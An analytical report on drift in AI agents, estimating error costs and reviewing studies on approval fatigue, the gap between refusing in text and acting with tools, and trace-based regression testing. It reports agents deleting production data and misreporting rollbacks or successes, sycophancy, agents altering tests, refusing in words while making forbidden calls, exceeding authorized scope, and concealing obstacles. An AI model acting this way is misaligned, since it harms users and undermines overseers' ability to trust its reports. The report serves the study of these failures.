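That happened to the engineer Alexey Grigorev in February 2026. He was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy whole cloud setups. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how the agent wiped the infrastructure of a separate course platform, including two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The automated snapshots disappeared too. Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that adds 10% to his costs, and AWS staff helped him restore the database in about 24 hours.

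A setup mistake on a new laptop, not drift, caused this deletion, according to Fortune (2026). Because of the mistake, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Claude had advised against putting the two sites on shared infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware. But the repair would have taken just as much work if a model update had caused the same command.

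Larger collections of cases show that repair is often difficult. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files and examined the consequences in 207 of them. Where they could tell whether the victim recovered, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were at least partly beyond repair. People are more likely to write about a lost drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so these shares probably overstate the damage in a typical case. The study doesn't list model drift as a cause, so it can't show how much of the damage came from drift.

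In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An agent that doesn't recognize the damage is poorly suited to repairing it. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and got his data back.

In a second case that Vanlightly describes, Google's Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, failed, and treated the attempt as a success. It then tried to move the user's files into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them one by one. When the user asked it to undo this, it looked for the files in a location that didn't exist.

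Vanlightly therefore recommends recovery systems that don't depend on the agent, such as a log of every operation, older versions of the data, and backups that the agent can't change. These systems lower c only if the shop sets them up before the error happens. They can't undo some actions, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read.

For other kinds of work, repair can take almost no effort. Programmers keep their code in version control, which stores earlier versions and shows each change. Anthropic lets Claude Code's automatic mode edit files inside a project without a safety check, partly because a person can review those edits later. If an agent's work stays in a draft until someone accepts it, drift may do little more harm than it would in a question-answering tool.

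### How many actions are irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Of these calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

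If these figures are right, most agent errors are either easy to reverse or seen by a person first. That is evidence against assuming that every agent has a u near 1 and a very high c.

The word "appeared" is needed because Claude classified the tool calls. For each one, it read the system prompt and the conversation so far, then judged the risk, the safeguards and the human involvement. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the customer data, so they checked the method on internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement that wasn't there. For example, when an agent was sorting customer messages, Claude could mistake one of them for a supervisor's instruction. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits.

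Other gaps could push the results in either direction. A customer's employees may review the agent's work later, which wouldn't appear in the data. Anthropic also couldn't separate real actions from tests and simulations, and many of the riskiest calls looked like security tests. The data cover one provider and overrepresent jobs with many calls, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

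The 0.8% is a share of calls, and a run can contain many calls. If irreversible calls were spread randomly, a run of 50 calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work. The shop's agent looks up an order, sends a refund and writes to the customer. The last two actions are hard to undo, so the low average is a poor guide to the shop's own risk.

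The study also doesn't report how often an irreversible action had nobody supervising it, the combination that matters most for u and c. It does show that humans were involved in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent work without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

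### How carefully do people approve?

A person who reviews every refund before it is issued lowers u only if they notice the wrong ones. If they approve everything, the agent's drift costs the shop as much as it would without them, plus the cost of their time.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. For example, it tried to read private messages, buy a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently delete an old timesheet.

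The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action let through 96 of the 238 unrequested ones, or about 40%. This somewhat overstates their carelessness, because 30 of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would have welcomed. Excluding that call, they still approved about a third. Nothing real was at stake in the eleven-minute study, so people might check more carefully if their own money were involved. They might also check less carefully after weeks of using an assistant.

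Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw fewer approval requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Most of their rules were "ask", and having fewer requests to read didn't make them stricter. When the assistant asked, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions.

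Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a worse result among professional testers. A research company hired 1,053 of them for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a normal approval request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

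Anthropic used this result to justify a new default in which an automatic check replaces most approvals, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. The decline over a session also fits other evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also identifies this fatigue as a core weakness.

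In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were safe. By comparison, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do disagree with the agent when they have a whole plan to consider.

A request for approval also has to show enough for the reviewer to judge the action. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of 290 reports of file misuse. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, they saw a request but couldn't tell from it what the command would do (some reports had both problems). Similarly, an employee who sees only "refund $120 to this customer" can't catch a refund on day 31 unless the request also shows the delivery date.

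*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users must pursue their own goal while checking each action for accuracy, safety and later consequences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that oversight varied with risk, trust and time pressure. It warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants.

The next table puts these error rates into the invented agent example, with 20 extra errors a day at $50 each:

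| Who or what checks | Share missed (u) | Harm per day |
|---|---|---|
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 0.40 | $403 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 0.86 | $864 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more requests | 0.95 | $950 |
| Anthropic's automatic check, same commands | 0.11 | $110 |

These are rough guides, because none of the studies tested errors from drift. A slightly late refund looks far more ordinary than a dangerous command, so reviewers might miss it more often. But an employee who knows the refund rules and has the order in front of them could do much better than someone in a simulation. The automatic check also did worse in an earlier Anthropic test, where it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what employees wanted.

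Human approval can still be worth the time. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, and at that pace an employee could approve 1,000 refunds in a little over two hours. In the example, cutting u from 0.8 to 0.4 would save about $400 a day. However, it would be hard for the employee to review the thousandth refund as carefully as the first.

### When a wrong answer costs more

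The order reverses if the question-answering tool gives advice on something more serious than returns. Suppose it answers medical or legal questions, and each wrong answer that someone acts on costs $10,000 on average. With the other inputs unchanged, the harm is

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $20,000 per day

That is 25 times the refund agent's $800, and it adds up to $680,000 over 34 days. The question-answering tool is the more expensive system when c exceeds $400, and a missed court deadline or a wrong dose could easily cost more than that.

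Readers may also catch fewer than the assumed nine out of ten wrong answers here. A customer can check a refund rule on a website, but a patient often asks about a dose because they don't know the answer. Anthropic similarly notes that checking agents' output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. If readers caught only half the errors, the daily harm would be $100,000. Software can also act on a wrong answer. Vanlightly points out that agents that only gather information can cause harm when people or other programs rely on their reports.

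Most of the difference in cost between a medical question-answering tool and a refund agent comes from the subject, so the comparison doesn't show that answers are more dangerous than actions. If an agent changed patients' prescriptions itself, its errors could also cost $10,000 each, and at a u of 0.8 its drift would cost $160,000 a day. When the task and stakes are the same, drift costs more in the system with fewer effective checks. That will usually be the agent, but this doesn't mean a company should watch all its agents more closely than all its question-answering tools.

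### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Drift has already caused harm through conversation alone. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it became sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update was deliberate, but nobody intended this change and no launch test covered it, so it counts as drift.

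OpenAI thinks the problem came from a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward agreement, and the company believes the new signals weakened the one that had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, not a controlled test of each change.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company launched the model based on the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

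The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. This case lasted about five days, compared with 34 for the change to Claude Code.

VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, retells an example from Bloomberg. Someone testing ChatGPT pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. A real patient could have received the same response.

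The reader is a weak safeguard in a case like this. People are likely to question an answer that contradicts them, but this update produced more answers that agreed with them. It probably raised both d, the rate of bad answers, and u, the share that people accepted. A user who wanted encouragement to stop taking medication would have had little reason to doubt a reply that praised the decision.

The number of users also made v very large. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them had just one conversation a week, that would be about 71 million conversations a day. Suppose the update made an additional one in every 100,000 conversations harmful, and one in ten of the people in those conversations acted on what they read. That would affect about 71 people a day, more than four times the number of wrong refunds in the agent example.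 All of these inputs except the 500 million are invented. OpenAI's account doesn't report how many people were harmed, and dollars would be a poor measure of a worsening illness.

### Agents can discover their own errors

The results an agent gets back can also reveal a mistake before it does harm, an advantage the shop example leaves out. A coding agent that drifts toward worse code may run its tests, see three fail, and fix the code in the next step.

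Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows an agent which files each command changed and holds the changes until the user accepts them. Agents using it noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the new file system and needed less attention from users.

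This feedback can lower u a lot. If tests catch 95% of the agent's extra errors in the original example, the daily harm falls from $800 to $50. Tests would have to catch 99% to bring it down to the question-answering tool's $10.

Tests catch only the errors they were written to catch, and agents can tamper with them. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include cases in which an agent changed the tests so that its faulty code would pass. Outside software, there is often no feedback on whether an action was right. The refund agent can learn from the payment system that $120 has reached the customer's card, but not that the shop should have kept the money.

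## Can tests of a model's answers reveal drift in its actions?

The shop could look for drift by asking the model the same questions every week, such as whether a customer can still return boots on day 31. This is easy and safe, because the model only writes text and doesn't pay any refunds. If the model refuses as often as it did at launch, the shop might conclude that its refund agent hasn't drifted either.

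There is a short argument against that conclusion:

1. A model's answer to a request and its tool calls for the same request can diverge.
2. If they can diverge, one can change while the other stays the same.
3. So a stable score on answers doesn't show that actions are stable.

Most of the evidence is for the first premise and comes from safety research, where the usual test is whether a model refuses a harmful request. The second premise needs separate evidence, because two things can differ and still change together. For example, a clock that is always ten minutes fast is still useful to anyone who knows about the error.

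### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, scored models' words and actions separately in the same runs. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Most requests were adversarial attempts to get data or actions that the rules forbid, and the rest were ordinary. The study produced 17,420 usable runs.

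For the action score, a program compared every tool call with a list of forbidden actions. A run failed if the model made even one forbidden call, whether or not a safeguard then blocked it. For the text score, another program searched the model's final message for refusal wording and for personal data that the researchers had planted in the records. The message passed if it contained refusal wording and none of the planted data. A "gap" is a run that passes the text score but fails the action score.

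In about a third of the runs, the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorized and to explain a refusal instead of calling tools. Even then, models refused in writing but made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the adversarial runs with this prompt. All six models did this at least once. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7%. In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of personal data in its text but put the real values in the tool call.

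Some of these refusals may have been genuine but made only after the model had acted. The model writes its final message after its tool calls, so it could have fetched a record, seen that it was private, and declined to share it. That is much better than passing the data on. If the tool call issued a refund, though, the customer would already have the money when she read the refusal.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, largely avoided this problem by looking for refusals in the same turn as the call, before the result came back. They gave seven small open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool that could fetch the page. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their calls, with rates ranging from zero for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo. The tool could only read pages, so the study doesn't show how often the models would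 refuse a payment in words and make it anyway.

An agent's words can also differ from its actions when no adversary is involved. In Xu and colleagues' tests, agents that failed after a service changed still reported success.

### The same request with and without tools

The shop's plan is to test the model in chat and infer what the agent will do. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) tests almost exactly that inference. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and half are harmless. Each request comes in three matching versions: one in plain chat, one with tools, and one with tools and adversarial wording. The researchers took the harmful requests that a model refused in chat and counted how many led to a forbidden tool call in the other versions.

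Between 10% and 52% did with ordinary wording, and the highest rate with adversarial wording was 66%. The table gives the results for ordinary wording. Its last column is not in the paper but is calculated from the paper's published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden calls on requests refused in chat | Forbidden calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
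| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat is some evidence of how a model will act with tools, since every model made forbidden calls less often on the requests it had refused. Llama's rate was about half as high on those requests. Qwen's was only ten points lower, so its refusals in chat were a weak predictor of what it would do with tools.

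Command R's numbers are low partly because it rarely used tools. It called a tool on 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden.

The versions with tools also include the tools' names, so Gupta and colleagues can't tell how much of the gap comes from the tools themselves and how much from the change in wording. They scored only the call that the model proposed, without running it. All five models are small or fairly old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to the leading models of late 2026.

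### Can actions change while answers stay the same?

A chat test can't reveal drift that comes from an agent's tools or memory if it runs without them. For example, if the agent's order service changes, a test that never calls that service will give the same result as before.

When the model itself changes, it helps to write the relationship down. Let r be the share of bad requests that the model refuses in chat. Let d be the share of those refused requests on which it acts anyway when it has tools, and let e be the same share for the requests it doesn't refuse. Then

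share of bad requests acted on = r × d + (1 − r) × e

A chat test measures only r, the share of requests the model refuses in chat. Suppose the shop's model refuses 90% of late returns in chat, but the agent pays out on 5% of those (d) and 50% of the rest. The agent then refunds 9.5% of all late returns. If an update raises d to 15%, the agent refunds 18.5%, so wrong refunds almost double while the chat score stays at 90%.

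Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B refused nearly the same share of harmful requests in chat (75.3% and 76.0%), but with tools, Qwen made a forbidden call on 54% of all the harmful requests and Llama on 29%. If a hosting company replaced one with the other under the same name, the chat refusal rate would change by less than one percentage point. Two versions of the same model may be more alike than these two, which come from different companies.

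The formula also shows how weak a signal the chat score can be when it does change. If d and e stay fixed, each point of lost refusals adds only e − d points of bad actions. For Qwen, a ten-point fall in chat refusals would add about one point, and for Llama about two and a half. (This assumes that the newly accepted requests behave like the ones the model already accepted.)

An edit to the harness can move actions a long way by itself. Cartagena and Teixeira tested three endings for the system prompt. One added nothing, one asked the model to check authorization, and one asked it to call tools proactively. The table shows the share of adversarial runs without a forbidden call:

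| Model | Nothing added | Check authorization | Use tools proactively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The gap between a model's best and worst result ranges from 21 points for Claude to 57 for GPT-5.2, even though each model's weights were the same in every column. A developer who adds "look everything up before you reply" to a prompt probably wouldn't think of it as a safety change, but that instruction closely resembles the ending in the last column.

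Much of this comes from how often the models used tools, as with Command R. With nothing added to the prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek looked safer when told to use tools because it used them less, which the researchers couldn't explain. These differences still matter to an operator, since a call the agent never makes does no harm, but a model that has become safer by making fewer calls may also have stopped doing its job.

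Encouraging tool use also affected ordinary requests, raising the share of runs with a forbidden call from 1.8% with nothing added to the prompt to 7.7%. Cartagena and Teixeira score these cases as false alarms, and DeepSeek accounts for most of them. At least one looks like a real overreach, in which DeepSeek was asked to check a single setting, found it, and then requested the entire configuration file.

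These results show that actions changed, but not that answers stayed the same. The breakdown by system prompt in Gupta and colleagues comes closer to showing both. Among requests that Mistral-7B refused in chat, it made a forbidden call on 25% with a neutral system prompt and on 49% with one that encouraged tool use. A chat test on those requests would have shown a 100% refusal rate under either prompt. The set of refused requests differed between the prompts, so part of the increase could come from the requests themselves.

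### When training on answers changes actions

If a model's answers and actions were completely separate, training it on text alone would not change its tool calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this by training their seven models further on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. None of the examples contained tool calls.

In three models, training to refuse harmful requests in text also reduced harmful tool calls. The share of harmful requests on which they called the tool fell by 19.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 54.8 for Hermes 3 and 61.5 for Mistral Nemo, although some harmful calls remained. All three still used the tool on about 95% or more of ordinary requests. A provider that strengthens or weakens refusals in text may therefore change what its customers' agents do, and in such cases a chat test could give a useful warning.

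The other four models reacted differently to the same training. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls, but its tool use on ordinary requests also fell from 100% to 81%. Qwen2.5-7B got stuck repeating fragments of tool calls. Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool on ordinary requests. If this happened to the model behind the refund agent, a test of written refusals would probably show an improvement, even though customers who were owed money received nothing.

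The researchers trained each model only once, so repeating the training might sort the models differently. Their experiments on the models' internal activity also gave mixed results. They found a pattern of activity that accompanies written refusals and added it to each model's activity just before the decision to call the tool. Compared with adding a random pattern of the same strength, this lowered the rate of calls by 71 percentage points in Mistral Nemo but raised it by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B.

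Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern, which weakened in four of their five models when tools were present. The weaker the pattern was, the more likely the model was to make a forbidden call. Restoring it to the level seen in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the forbidden calls, mostly because the model then called no tool at all. So written refusals and tool calls seem to share some internal mechanisms, but how much they share depends on the model.

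Tests of a model's actions can't replace tests of its answers either. When Nawal and colleagues gave Mistral-7B harmful requests, it called the tool on only 8% of them but gave harmful answers to 67%, mostly using information from its training.

### Changes between versions

The three refusal studies compare different models and prompts, but an operator usually faces a new version of a model already in use. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), compares two successive models in simulated security tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol took the most serious kind of unrequested, out-of-scope action in 6% of runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 29%.

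In the ten scenarios that most often led to such actions, Astra, the newer model, asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never asked. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and Astra treated that as permission in 44% of runs. Anyone who counted only the requests for permission would have rated Astra as more careful than GPT-5.6 Sol.

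Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed was out of scope, reduced the runs with out-of-scope actions from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Souly and colleagues warn that Astra may have acted as it did partly because it detected signs of a simulation.

OpenAI, however, reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In another internal test, which recreated a real incident, Sol exceeded its authority 48% of the time and Astra never did, as The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports.

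Both sets of results could be right, because a new version can behave better in everyday work and worse when it is stuck. OpenAI's larger simulation used its staff's coding tasks, while Souly and colleagues built difficult situations in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. For the shop, even a test of actions in one setting may be a poor guide to actions in another.

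In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, nearly two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the company's safety report, which found that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents' work. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on that work. Of these sources, this one comes closest to showing the second premise between two versions of one model, because actions stayed roughly steady while words changed. A shop would worry more about actions changing while words stayed steady. The same report found more signs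 that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized when it was being evaluated, so its steady results on actions are less certain than they look.

### What a test over time would need

None of the three refusal studies followed a model over time. Cartagena and Teixeira, for example, collected all their data on February 14 and 15, 2026. The studies show that a model's answers and actions can differ on a given day, mostly under adversarial requests, but they don't show how often actions drift while answers stay the same.

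To find out, researchers would have to send matched requests, with and without tools, to the same endpoint for months. Gupta and colleagues' design would suit this well. The requests should include ordinary borderline cases, such as a return on day 31, because few of the shop's customers are trying to trick the agent.

The wording of the test prompts would have to stay fixed. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, replacing only the phrase that named the requested action with a neutral one changed the rate of tool calls by 19 points on average. The system prompt and tool definitions should stay fixed for the same reason. A second series of tests could use the shop's live harness and record every edit to it, so that the researchers can tell a change in the model from a change in its instructions.

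The scoring method also has to stay the same. Fixed rules can score tool calls, but Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to decide which answers counted as refusals. If the judging model changed partway through, the answer score could change even if the tested model didn't. If the researchers kept the original responses, they could rescore them all with one judge. They could also run the same tests on an open-weight model on their own unchanged machines. If that model's scores changed too, the test would probably be the cause.

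Detecting small changes requires many runs. With about 252 runs in each group, Cartagena and Teixeira could not reliably detect differences smaller than 10 to 13 points. The shop would need about 590 independent runs before the change and 590 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 5 wrong refunds in 100.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 in API fees for the whole experiment, an average of $20 per model. At that price, repeating it monthly would cost about $240 per model per year.

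## What should be measured to detect drift in an agent's actions?

Testing an agent's actions requires a record of them, which most agents can keep. Each run of the refund agent can produce a trace, a log of every tool call with its arguments, result and time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that testing should start from traces because many failures are visible only there. For example, the agent might refund the boots twice, notice, and reverse one payment. The customer would end up with the right amount and a polite message, but the shop would still want to know about the duplicate refund.

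Log-probability tracking can reveal that the model has changed, but the shop has to compare traces from before and after the change to find out whether the refunds have changed too.

### Counting tools

The cheapest measure is how often the agent uses each tool. Suppose someone edits the refund agent's system prompt. The shop takes 1,000 cases from before the edit and 1,000 from after it, and notes which tool settled each case:

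| Tool that settled the case | Before | After | Expected in each period | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 400 | 450 | 425 | 2.94 |
| Exchange | 300 | 290 | 295 | 0.17 |
| Store credit | 200 | 190 | 195 | 0.26 |
| Pass to an employee | 100 | 70 | 85 | 5.29 |

If the edit had no effect, each tool should settle about the same number of cases in both periods. A chi-squared test measures how far the real counts are from that even split. It squares each count's distance from the expected number, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results. The two refund counts each give 25²/425, or 2.94 together, and the total for all four tools is 8.66. With four tools, chance would produce a total above 7.81 only 5% of the time, so the agent's choices have probably changed.

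Refunds changed by the most cases, rising from 400 to 450, but cases passed to an employee contributed most to the measured drift because their fall from 100 to 70 was a larger relative change. The shop should probably start by reviewing the kinds of cases the agent used to pass on.

The table counts cases rather than calls because calls within a run depend on each other. If the agent looked up one order ten times, counting calls would treat those lookups as ten independent choices.

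A harmless change in customer behavior can produce the same result. After Christmas, more people return unwanted gifts, so refunds rise even if the agent treats each request as before. Comparing only one kind of request, such as refunds for boots that don't fit, removes some of this effect, and sending the agent the same test requests before and after removes nearly all of it.

The totals can also hide drift. If the agent starts refunding 50 late returns and refusing 50 valid ones, the number of refunds stays the same.

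### Arguments, order, length and requests for help

Tool counts don't show how much money the agent pays out. Suppose it used to refund a single item in 90% of refunds and the whole order in 10%, and the shares are now 80% and 20%. One common measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With p for the new shares and q for the old ones, it is

D = p₁ × ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ × ln(p₂/q₂)

which here comes to 0.044. Identical shares give zero. There is no natural alarm level, so the shop would compare 0.044 with the usual difference between two ordinary weeks. If a value appears that never occurred before, D becomes infinite, and software usually avoids this by adding a small amount to every count.

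This measure could catch the shift from "comprehensive" to "quick" data checks that irrelevant memories caused. If the shop tracked refunds in dollars, a price rise would also trigger it, so tracking each refund as a share of the item's price is better. But the measure would miss a payment service's switch from cents to dollars, because the agent would keep sending the same numbers.

To compare the order of calls, the shop can count the edits (insertions, deletions and replacements) needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose the agent normally finds the order, checks that the boots have arrived, issues the refund and writes to the customer. If it starts issuing the refund before checking, the change counts as two edits. Dividing by the four calls gives a distance of 0.5. Swapping two harmless lookups gives the same distance, so someone still has to review the calls behind a high value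 to see whether the change matters.

Run length is the number of steps in a run, and a retry is a repeated call with the same arguments. Longer runs may mean a tool has changed its format and the agent keeps trying the old one. Shorter runs may mean the agent has stopped checking the warehouse, or that a better model needs fewer lookups. A slow payment service causes retries even without drift. It makes sense to count repeated payments separately, since repeating a lookup does almost no harm.

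The shop can also track how often the agent asks a question or passes a case to an employee. If the number falls, the agent may be settling $900 disputes itself, or fewer customers may have had disputes that week. A rise isn't always reassuring, because an agent may ask and then go ahead without a real answer, as GPT-6 Astra often did. The shop therefore needs to record what the agent does after it asks.

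### Rule violations and final states

All the measures so far detect changes in the agent's behavior, but not whether that behavior is wrong. To count violations, someone first has to write rules for what the agent must not do, such as "never refund more than the customer paid" and "never refund an order twice". A program can then check every trace against these rules. The violation rate is the share of runs that break at least one rule, and the shop can count serious violations separately.

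Once the rules exist, running the checks takes few resources. They catch forbidden actions even when tool counts and run lengths look normal. They also raise false alarms when the rules are out of date. If the shop extends its refund window for the holidays but nobody updates the rule, the checks will flag every valid refund on day 31 as a violation.

Developers seem to write few tests for requirements such as security, privacy, performance and policy compliance. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which about 7–8% of tests covered such requirements.

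The final state of the affected system takes the most work to measure. The shop gives the agent a test copy of its order and payment systems, runs a task, and compares the resulting records with the correct ones. Benchmarks such as τ-bench and OSWorld score agents in a similar way. Someone has to build the copy, reset it after each run, and work out the correct result for every task.

This can catch the switch from cents to dollars, as long as the test payment service switches too. But a strict comparison would also fail a run because the agent added a useful note to the order. The shop should compare only the fields that matter, such as the amount, recipient and status.

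A correct final state doesn't guarantee that the agent behaved well. An agent can read another customer's private messages during a task and still leave the payment records correct.

### Turning recorded runs into tests

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services test traces automatically. Their software records each conversation turn in the format of OpenTelemetry, a widely used tracing system, with separate entries for operations such as model and tool calls. A test checks the trace for particular calls and arguments.

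In one test of a driver-assistance agent, a customer gives a new phone number. The test passes only if the trace contains both a customer lookup and an update that includes the new number and the right customer ID. The wording of the agent's reply doesn't matter, so developers can translate the request into another language and keep the same check.

Other tests check the order of calls. For example, an agent that diagnoses cloud failures has to look at the system's architecture before it reads the error logs. Several cloud services produce similar errors, so reading the logs first could lead it to the wrong cause.

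Some decisions come late in a conversation and are hard to reach in a test. For these, Kohl and colleagues replace the model in the early turns with a mock that returns scripted responses. In a test of appointment booking, the mock handles the greeting and the vehicle check, and then the real model takes over. The test checks whether the agent looked for appointments and booked the right one for winter tires.

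Scripted responses make tests fast, cheap and repeatable. Because they stay the same when the real model changes, a test that uses only scripted responses can reveal a broken tool or harness, but not a change in the model. Kohl and colleagues report easier debugging and earlier discovery of faults, but they base this on their own projects and don't compare results with and without the method.

### Regression suites when runs vary

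A regression suite is a fixed set of tasks that developers rerun to find what has become worse. In ordinary software, one failed test usually means a fault. But an agent's results vary from run to run, so developers have to run each task several times and compare its success rate with earlier ones.

The shop also needs to know how much those rates vary when nothing changes. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran each agent in two separate sessions with the same model, persona, memories and rules, then replaced only the model. They counted a difference as drift only if it was larger than the difference between the two same-model sessions and its confidence interval excluded zero.

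Across 5,760 runs with three open-weight models, some but not all replacements caused significant drift in how well the agents followed rules. All the models had promised to comply, so here too a test of answers would have missed the difference in actions.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adds a minimum size for the drop. The shop chooses the smallest fall in success that it cares about, and the comparison has three possible results:

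- Fail, if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as the minimum.
- Pass, if the drop is not significant and there were enough runs to have a good chance of detecting one that matters.
- Inconclusive in all other cases.

The refund agent's drop from 95 to 92 correct cases out of 100 isn't statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in five. But 100 runs are too few to detect a three-point drop reliably, so the result is inconclusive. Bhardwaj recommends that a person review such a release before it goes out.

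Setting a minimum size for the change prevents alarms over trivial differences. With 100,000 cases in each period, even a change from 40.0% to 40.6% would be statistically significant.

However, if the true drop exactly equals the minimum, random variation will make the observed drop smaller than the minimum about half the time. The rule will therefore miss about half of these drops no matter how many runs the shop does, although the paper gives a higher detection rate. To catch most five-point drops, the shop would have to set the minimum well below five points.

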